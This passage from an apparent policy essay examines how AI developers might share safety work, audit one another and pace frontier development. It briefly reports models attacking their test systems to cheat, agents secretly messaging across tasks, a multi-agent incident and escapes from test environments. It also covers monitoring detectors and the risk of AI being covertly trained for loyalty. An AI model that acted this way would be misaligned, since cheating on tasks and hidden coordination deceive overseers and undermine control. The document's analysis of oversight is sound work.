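Neither company gave up much, since the models were already on sale and neither side handed over weights, training data or unreleased systems. No outside body supervised the tests or required the companies to fix anything. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms of use. Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety tests. The two companies could apparently keep cooperating on safety during a commercial dispute, at least when the cooperation was this limited.

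### Lending a model to rivals

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing to share Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic decided against a general release because attackers could use the same ability. Instead, it let selected organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems first. The launch partners included Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Apple, but not OpenAI. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use.

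Google and Microsoft compete with Anthropic in AI, but all three depend on much of the same software, and a flaw in it could harm them all. The partners could query the model, but Anthropic did not give them its weights or explain how it had trained it. Anthropic set the terms and could withdraw access. It kept its main advantage, as SEMATECH's members kept theirs when they worked on equipment they all bought from the same suppliers. Anthropic also showed large potential customers what its model could do, so its motives were probably partly commercial.

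### Calls to slow down together

By mid-2026 many people at the companies wanted an agreement on how fast to develop AI. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it. Because each company was under pressure not to slow down alone, the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

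The statement committed no company to anything. John Schulman, Thinking Machines' chief scientist, wrote that he signed partly because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies might need to coordinate. That could matter if developers are racing mainly because each expects the others to, as in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model. A public statement may change those expectations, though most signers do not decide what their companies build.

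Amodei made a more specific proposal in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for acting now: AI was already speeding up its own development, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could go wrong. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group might be able to take over much of the internet. He proposed three steps:

1. Each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access to its offices and systems, much like an employee's.
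2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, despite the difficulty of checking compliance.

He did not propose to stop training models. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models then were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. Researchers could now learn a great deal from an extra year or two. The case for slowing down therefore depends on how well the companies use the time, which an agreement on speed would not guarantee.

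The second step most resembles pooling, and competition law may forbid parts of it. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a law that would make some of this compulsory. The law would require developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pace the development of the most capable models more generally. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

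Amodei also argues that competition can spread good practice. He writes that when recruits choose Anthropic for a particular safety practice and say so to the companies they turned down, those companies soon become more interested in adopting it. He calls this a "race to the top". It would let rivals improve without any agreement, much as drug companies switched to deep tanks after learning that Pfizer's worked. His evidence is mainly his own experience, and the method works better for practices that help a company recruit or sell than for those that slow it down.

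### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that has advanced furthest. They work inside a developer for an extended period, check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. They examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside some large banks. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that they would have desks, access badges and company laptops, and that Altman called the plan a "great idea" and promised to follow it.

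In October Anthropic announced that it had given this kind of access to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations can publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

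An outside evaluator at OpenAI in May might have asked why agents on separate tasks were exchanging messages. This is speculation, but OpenAI's own staff saw several signs of trouble and continued, and an outside evaluator would have had less reason to worry about the schedule.

METR now works inside two competing developers, so it may notice hazards they share, as MITRE does for airlines. Each company will presumably want METR to keep its secrets from the other. Unless the contracts let METR pass on a warning without naming its source, METR could know about a danger at one company and be unable to alert the other. The companies have let some of the same people look at both, but they have not pooled anything directly through this arrangement.

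### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the accord's terms as voluntary commitments.

Mascellino lists four layers of checks that each company should set up:

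- controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use
- an internal team that makes sure those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- a committee of independent directors that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes the problems

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which is the only part of the accord that involves much pooling. Otherwise, each company will write its own controls and hire its own auditor, and none has to share its findings with the others.

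The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed on some in December after meeting the administration's AI task force. They are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026. By the end of January 2027, they should have minimum internal standards in place and aim for the board committee to have met. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

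The same task force had told companies in October to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But the accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). In early December, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles for responsible development, which followed a meeting with King Charles III (LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

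### A standards body of their own

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to found a joint standards body without government oversight, The Information reported in September in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 and had apparently not done so by early December.

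The founders are modeling their body on FINRA, the organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. FINRA can fine or expel firms. Federal law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong, so an expelled firm may have to close. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, supervises FINRA. The AI companies have not said what powers their body would have. Without a law requiring membership, a developer that disliked a ruling could leave.

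Nuclear operators also founded their own inspectorate, INPO, but they had a regulator that could shut down a plant and an insurer that charged more for bad grades. The AI body would start with neither, which would make it more like the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in its early years, when members that ignored the rules faced no penalty. Certified auditors would improve on that programme, as long as a bad audit had consequences.

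### Are the companies policing themselves?

Critics say these arrangements let the companies choose their own supervisors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026) observed that the two companies were asking for outside checks while building private ones, which left open who would regulate dangerous models. The table compares the main checks on this point.

| Check | Who chooses the checkers | What they can do |
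|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Anthropic | Publish reports, with narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | OpenAI | Publish reports, with redactions and possible delays |
| External auditors under the accord | Each company | Assess whether its controls work |
| OpenAI's nonprofit safety committee | The nonprofit's board | Delay or halt the release of a model |
| The planned standards body | Not announced | Set standards and certify auditors |

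A company that picks and pays its auditor may prefer one that is easy to satisfy. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a professional auditor asked for rules on who may audit AI companies and how, partly because careless auditors could otherwise undercut careful ones. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who went further and argued that the risks will fall only through "robust legal liability, regulation" and a change in the race between developers. Bill Gates and Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, have also criticised self-regulation.

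OpenAI's record partly supports these critics. Not For Private Gain points out that the company had promised to update its safety framework before any model reached a critical level of danger. It then rated its Astra model critical for cyber attacks without having made the update. But internal checks have had some effect. The chair of the nonprofit's safety committee testified that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and that nobody at the company had resisted.

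The companies' main reply is that they have asked for more government oversight than they are getting. Their standards body was originally going to be under federal supervision, but a draft executive order did not get enough support within the administration. Amodei wants legislation, and Lehane said OpenAI would support bipartisan bills on catastrophic risks. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called the White House accord "a start", and the accord states that its measures may eventually become law.

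This reply is partly fair, since the companies can't pass laws and Trump opposes new AI rules. But they could do more without a new law. They could write penalties into the standards body's contracts, let that body choose the auditors, and agree to publish the audit results. Nuclear operators gave INPO the power to inspect and grade every plant without waiting for Congress to require it.

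## What would joining two AI developers' research involve?

Suppose two AI developers, A and B, agree to combine their alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. A and B are invented, as are all the figures about them. A's best model is about six months ahead of B's and eight months ahead of one from a third developer, C, which is not part of the agreement. If the joint research goes well for a year, A and B plan to train their next large model together.

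Both could gain from the first stage, because each has probably found problems that the other has missed. Joint training would be harder to agree on, since B would get a model that A could have had to itself. In return, A would get more time to fix dangers. If A trained alone, it could pause for six months before B caught up. If A and B trained together, their nearest rival would be C, and they could pause for eight months. Two extra months may not seem enough to A, so it would probably also ask for money or some of B's computing power.

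Real developers have little to copy here, since even OpenAI's promise to assist a rival leaves the terms open.

### Who would move, and who would employ them?

A and B might start with a joint laboratory of 60 people, half from each company. The most useful people would be those who worked on the latest models, because they know which written methods work, but their managers would be the least willing to spare them. Lending staff temporarily, as at SEMATECH, would suit the first stage because everyone would keep their employer, shares and a job to return to.

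The shares would create a conflict of interest. Suppose a researcher from A is due to receive $3 million in A's shares over the next three years. If they find a flaw that delays A's next model and the share price falls by 10 per cent, their shares will be worth $300,000 less. The companies could replace some of these shares with an equal mix of A's and B's, or pay bonuses for flaws that either company confirms. A mix is harder to arrange if B is still private, because its shares have no market price and staff can't easily sell them.

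The laboratory would also need a director. A director from A would make B's staff feel taken over, while two equal directors might disagree about every important decision. One compromise is a director from A and a safety chief from B who can stop an experiment but isn't responsible for meeting deadlines.

Lending staff would work less well for joint training. Staff make many linked decisions during a large training run, so they need one chain of command and probably one employer. Moving to a new company would mean new contracts and shares, and some people would refuse. A and B cannot promise each other where their staff will work, as OpenAI's board found in 2023 when most employees threatened to leave for Microsoft.

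People who returned to B would take with them what they had learned about A's methods. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, bans most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Confidentiality agreements are still legal, but a researcher who has seen an approach fail at A will not try it at B. The companies could agree to keep returning staff away from model training for six months, by which time some of A's secrets would be out of date. But B would have to pay scarce specialists to do something else in the meantime, so it would probably ask for a shorter period.

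### Which secrets should they share first?

A's secrets include its training recipes, the data, settings and methods that produce a good model. The table ranks what A could share, starting with the safest. B would face similar choices, though it would have less of a lead to lose.

| What A shares | What B gains | What A risks | Can A take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Advice from the people who developed them | Very little | No, but it hardly matters |
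| Safety findings | Early warning of flaws in its own models | Embarrassment, lawsuits, clues for attackers | No |
| Source code | Working tools, and months of engineering saved | Exposure of its methods and security weaknesses | Partly, since B can delete files |
| Training recipes | Most of what it needs to catch up | Its lead over B | No |
| Model weights | A finished model | Theft and misuse by anyone who copies them | Only if nobody has copied them |

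Weights come last because a leak could harm people outside both companies. A thief could run the model without A's monitoring and train away its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Losing the recipes might be worse for A's business, because weights go out of date when the next model appears, while a good recipe would help B build several more models.

Describing a safety problem, such as a model escaping from a test environment, gives competitors little advantage, but explaining how to fix it gives them more. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test with very hard tasks in which models could cheat by attacking the systems around them. An earlier model, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributes Astra's better behaviour to changes ranging from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, to more careful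 grading later on. A rival that learned exactly how OpenAI made these changes would also learn something about training better models.

A and B therefore could not share alignment research in any depth while keeping their training recipes completely secret. They could agree to share any method that clearly reduces a danger, even if it also improves performance, and let an outside reviewer settle disputes. Without such a rule, each company would be tempted to classify its best safety work as a commercial secret.

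Some alignment research also requires access to a model's inner workings. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it writes and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. A could explain such a system to B, but B's researchers would need access to A's model to test whether the system worked on it.

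B's researchers would not need a copy of A's weights, because they could study the model on A's computers. In October 2024, Anthropic published plans for research tools that work without direct access to weights (Anthropic, 2026). Anyone who did need direct access would get it temporarily, after giving a reason and getting another employee's approval. A could use similar tools and rules for B's researchers.

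The two companies could also build a smaller model for joint research and give everyone in the laboratory full access to it. Felstead lists joint models for safety testing and shared computing power for safety work among the ways developers could collaborate. A small model is safer to share, but it may not behave like a large one. Sharing computing power would help because safety work can require a lot of it. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

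If the arrangement ended early, B could return documents and delete code, but it would keep most of what its staff had learned. A could protect itself by sharing in stages, each worthwhile even if the next never happens. For the first three months, the companies might only exchange safety findings and test each other's models. They could then share monitoring code, but hold back training recipes until they had signed terms for joint training. Britain did the opposite in 1941, when it gave the Americans its atomic findings before agreeing on any terms. A and B should also promise to keep warning each other about dangers in shared methods after they separate.

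### Vetting and insider threats

Each company would also be trusting people the other had hired. The Americans accepted Britain's clearance of Klaus Fuchs without checking him again. Each company could run its own checks on everyone from the other who would see its most sensitive work. That would slow the start and might offend people, so the companies should agree on it before they choose the staff.

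AI developers have acknowledged that malicious insiders are hard to stop. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard it was preparing for more dangerous models, so that the standard no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a government. The earlier version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a government. A joint laboratory would increase the number of possible insiders.

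Suppose 500 people at A can reach its most sensitive research, and each has a one in 5,000 chance of stealing it in any year. The chance of at least one theft is then about 9.5 per cent a year. It rises to 18 per cent if 500 people from B get the same access, but only to 10 per cent if A admits just the 30 in the joint laboratory. The real probabilities are unknown, but a small laboratory adds much less risk for A than opening its files to all of B.

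Anthropic's 2024 plans also included compartmentalisation, with several levels of clearance and permissions for each role, and called for planting fake model weights to catch intruders. These measures would limit what a thief could take, but strict compartments would hinder alignment research. Someone trying to explain why a model deceives its users may need to know about its data, training and internal activity. The best alignment researchers would therefore need access as broad as Fuchs had.

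### Whose safety rules would apply?

The largest developers publish frameworks that describe which abilities would make a model dangerous and how the developer would respond. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development among the features these policies share, though the policies differ. Those differences would matter greatly to companies that wanted to train a model together.

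OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has the most explicit rules about stopping development. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to severe harm: making biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated High could make existing dangers significantly worse, and needs strong safeguards before release. If a model is rated Critical, meaning it could create a new kind of danger, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

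Anthropic's original policy made a similar promise to pause if the company could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that one executive argued promises by a single company made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic has since clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks that appropriate. Its newer policy relies more on published safety goals and on reports that estimate the risk from its models.

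Google DeepMind has its own Frontier Safety Framework. The table compares its September 2025 version with the other two companies' rules.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is AI speeding up AI research too much? | Critical if it makes a generation of progress in a fifth of the time needed in 2024, or acts as a superhuman researcher | When it doubles the overall rate of AI progress | When progress is substantially faster than in the past |
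| Must development stop? | Yes, at Critical, until OpenAI specifies adequate safeguards | No, but the company may pause | A response plan may include a pause |
| Who decides? | The chief executive or a delegate, though the board can reverse the decision | Company leaders, though an independent trust can request outside review of risk reports | Internal safety councils approve the response |

A and B could try to adopt the stricter rule on every question. Suppose A uses Anthropic's rules, B uses OpenAI's, and their joint model triples the pace of AI progress. The model would pass A's threshold, which is a doubling of the pace, but A's rules would not require a halt. B's rules would require a halt at the Critical level, but the model might not have reached it, since B's measure is a fivefold increase. Combining A's threshold with B's response would halt the project once the pace doubled. Neither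 company had accepted a rule that strict, so they would have to negotiate a new one.

They would also have to decide whether C's behaviour could change the rules. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous model with weaker protection, but it would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. In a joint project, neither A nor B would have to worry about the other undercutting it, but C could still give them a reason to relax their safeguards.

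Any joint rule would need a procedure for changing it, because neither partner could rely on a rule that the other could amend alone. Anthropic issued five versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* between February and July 2026, ending with version 3.4. OpenAI was rewriting its own framework in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements and may define catastrophic risk differently.

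### Who could stop the work?

Published rules are an imperfect guide to what companies do. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI decided that Astra might have Critical cyberattack abilities. It had already paused some training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face attack, and it kept its largest planned run on hold, but some work on Astra continued under stricter controls. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August and formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September. It released the model two days later, as its *Safety overview* (2026) announced.

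OpenAI says it had strengthened its safeguards enough by then. That may be true, but the company decided for itself how much was enough. Anthropic, which no longer has a duty to pause, delayed its next model by at least six weeks that November. An outsider could not have predicted from the written rules which company would wait longer.

The people who apply the rules can change too. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

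A and B could learn more by giving both safety teams the same simulated incident, without letting them confer, and comparing when each decided to stop. They could use the results to write a plan like the safety integration plans that merging American railways must file. Their plan could also name a person who can halt the work, which the railway plans do not.

If both companies have such a person, they must decide whether one objection is enough or both must object. Suppose each safety team notices 70 per cent of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of safe experiments. If the teams judge independently, the two rules give very different results.

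| Rule | Real dangers stopped | Safe experiments stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Either team can stop the work | 91 per cent | 19 per cent |
| Both teams must agree | 49 per cent | 1 per cent |

Letting either team stop the work is better when a missed danger could be catastrophic and a pause lasts only a few days. Letting one team impose a long pause is harder to defend, because one partner might use the pause to gain a commercial advantage. The companies could let either team stop the work for up to two weeks and require an independent panel to approve any longer pause.

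When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. The company expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A joint laboratory could adopt this rule directly, because it leaves little to argue about during an incident.

The companies would have more time to argue about planned training runs. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before a developer continues any major run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Ideally, these would be full safety cases, the detailed arguments that other high-risk industries use to show a system is safe enough. OpenAI admits it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Writing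 even an imperfect safety case would make A and B state their assumptions, so each could challenge the other's before training started.

### What would they owe to investors?

Anthropic has been a listed company since November 2026, so a real agreement of this kind might involve public shareholders. It is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors do not have to choose the most profitable option. Delaware law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects.

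A company like this could therefore share valuable safety research with a rival if its directors had good reasons. Courts are unlikely to overrule directors who were well informed, had no personal stake in the decision and reached a conclusion that a sensible person could accept. But shareholders can still sue over how directors struck the balance. In a listed company, they need only $2 million of shares between them, a tiny stake in a company of Anthropic's size.

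A company's directors could easily justify sharing safety findings, because doing so costs little and a disaster at one developer would hurt them all. It would be harder to justify giving a rival the method for training the company's best model, especially if the company got nothing in return that shareholders could value. The directors would need to record why they expected the joint project to reduce danger and what they had done to limit the cost.

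If A were listed, it would also have to disclose important agreements promptly, so it could not keep a major deal with B secret for long. Staff in the joint laboratory might learn of a delay to A's next model before A's investors did. Both companies would have to stop those staff from trading A's shares while they knew something the market didn't.

Large investors and suppliers may have claims of their own. Vaithyanathan (2026), in *Why Merger Law Misses Frontier AI's Ownership Structure*, describes how Microsoft came to hold about 27 per cent of OpenAI, along with contractual rights that the two companies have renegotiated several times. In an earlier review, the British competition authority noted that Microsoft had an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property. If B had an investor with similar rights, A would need to know whether they covered inventions from the joint laboratory.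 Otherwise A might share a method with B and unknowingly license it to a much larger competitor.

Bills for computing power can also show a supplier how a competing laboratory works and what it is preparing, as Vaithyanathan points out. Even if A and B agreed to keep a secret from everyone else, an unusually large order could reveal part of it to their supplier.

### Would one joint project be safer than several?

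If A and B trained together successfully, other developers might want to join, or governments might make them. In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China proposed a Manhattan Project-style programme to build AGI. Others want several governments to build it together. *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, assesses how desirable such a project would be and what form it should take. The series includes *An international project to develop AGI*, in which the philosopher William MacAskill drafts a treaty for one.

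Forethought's researchers describe this work as unfinished, but it shows that an international project need not resemble a weapons programme. Rose Hadshar, one of them, has discussed a model based on Intelsat, which a coalition of governments led by the United States set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Its members invested in the system and voted roughly in proportion to how much they used it. A similar AGI project would treat AI as commercial infrastructure. Members would have a financial reason to stay, but the richest countries would probably have the most votes.

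The main safety argument for a single project is that each separate project adds a chance of disaster. Suppose four developers each have a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chances are independent. The probability that at least one causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5 per cent. If two of them merge and the joint project is as safe as either was alone, three developers remain and the probability falls to 14.3 per cent. With only one project, it would be 5 per cent.

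This is the reverse of the arithmetic for COVID-19 vaccines, because with AI one failure, rather than one success, might affect everyone. But merging A and B reduces the risk only if their joint project has less than a 9.75 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and increases it if the chance is higher. The argument is also weaker if all the developers use similar methods, since they might then all make the same mistake.

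A joint project could be more dangerous than two separate ones because it would lose independent checks. Competitors have the skill to find failures that a developer has missed and a reason to publicise them. OpenAI and Anthropic found such failures when they tested each other's models. A single project would also end the "race to the top" that Amodei describes, since recruits who disliked its safety practices would have nowhere else to go.

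### The case against a single Western project

Hadshar and Tom Davidson concluded in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that it is very unclear whether centralising AGI development in the West would be good or bad. Their best guess was that it would be bad overall, mainly because it would concentrate power.

A single project would control more computing power and talent than any company does now, and fewer outside experts could tell if its leaders were misusing them. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so the rest of the world might have worse access to advanced AI. It would probably also work more closely with the US government. Hadshar and Davidson fear that a small group could use such a project to seize power, for example by secretly training its AI systems to be loyal to them. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a larger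 danger, that the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice without anyone planning it.

Supporters of a single project can answer that rules could forbid this. A law could limit what the project may do, make it publish its risk assessments and let many companies sell services based on its models. Hadshar and Davidson agree that such rules would help but doubt they would last. A company that treats its customers badly may lose them to a competitor, but a project without competitors could ignore or change the rules once it was powerful enough. An international project might be harder for one government to capture, if its members could really refuse to cooperate.

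The effect on China is harder to predict. Combining Western computing power might increase the American lead, which would leave more time for safety work. But China might centralise its own research in response or try harder to steal the project's models. It might also try to slow the project down, perhaps by blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. And if politicians had justified the project as a way to beat China, they might find it harder to pause it when a pause was needed.

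In the example of A, B and C, a response from C could easily cancel the benefit of joining. By joining, A and B gained two months in which they could safely stop. If C responded by working a third faster, it would make eight months of progress in six, and A and B would have gained nothing. Secrecy might make such a response less likely, but a merger of two leading developers would be almost impossible to hide.

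Combining projects could also make security better or worse. One project would have fewer systems to defend and probably more help from the government. But it would be a more attractive target, and attackers might start earlier. A very large project could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller ones combined. Hadshar and Davidson think one project's model weights would be harder to steal, so fewer groups could do it. China might still succeed, since it would have the skill and a stronger motive.

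They also expected regulation to keep competition between Western companies under control. They acknowledged that they could be wrong, and so far they have been too optimistic. By early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law to control the pace of AI development, and the White House accord was voluntary. This makes the case for fewer projects somewhat stronger than it looked in 2024. But the danger of concentrated power has not shrunk, and some of the companies prefer a different approach. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* favours collective action among separate developers, combined with government measures to influence their pace.

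Hadshar and Davidson's conclusion also depends on their estimate of the risk of doom from misaligned AI. They put it below 10 per cent, which they say is lower than many others do. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent might accept much more concentrated power in exchange for a modest reduction in that risk. That person could agree with Hadshar and Davidson about everything a joint project would do and still disagree about whether to build it.

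### Joining only part of the work

Some proposals would keep several organisations involved while pooling the most dangerous work. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a central project could do only pretraining and safety testing. It would have to share models nearly as capable as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. Alternatively, companies could stay separate but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.

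A third idea would limit how far one company could get ahead. The leader would have to sell competitors the weights of models that used a tenth as much effective computing power as its best one. This would give B something useful to build on while A kept its newest model. More companies would also hold powerful weights, so every buyer would need good security.

In a smaller version of the first proposal, A and B could pretrain one model together, then adapt it separately and sell competing products. Each would keep its own safety team, with the right to publish any problems it found in the shared model. B's researchers would still have a reason to look for mistakes that A's had missed.
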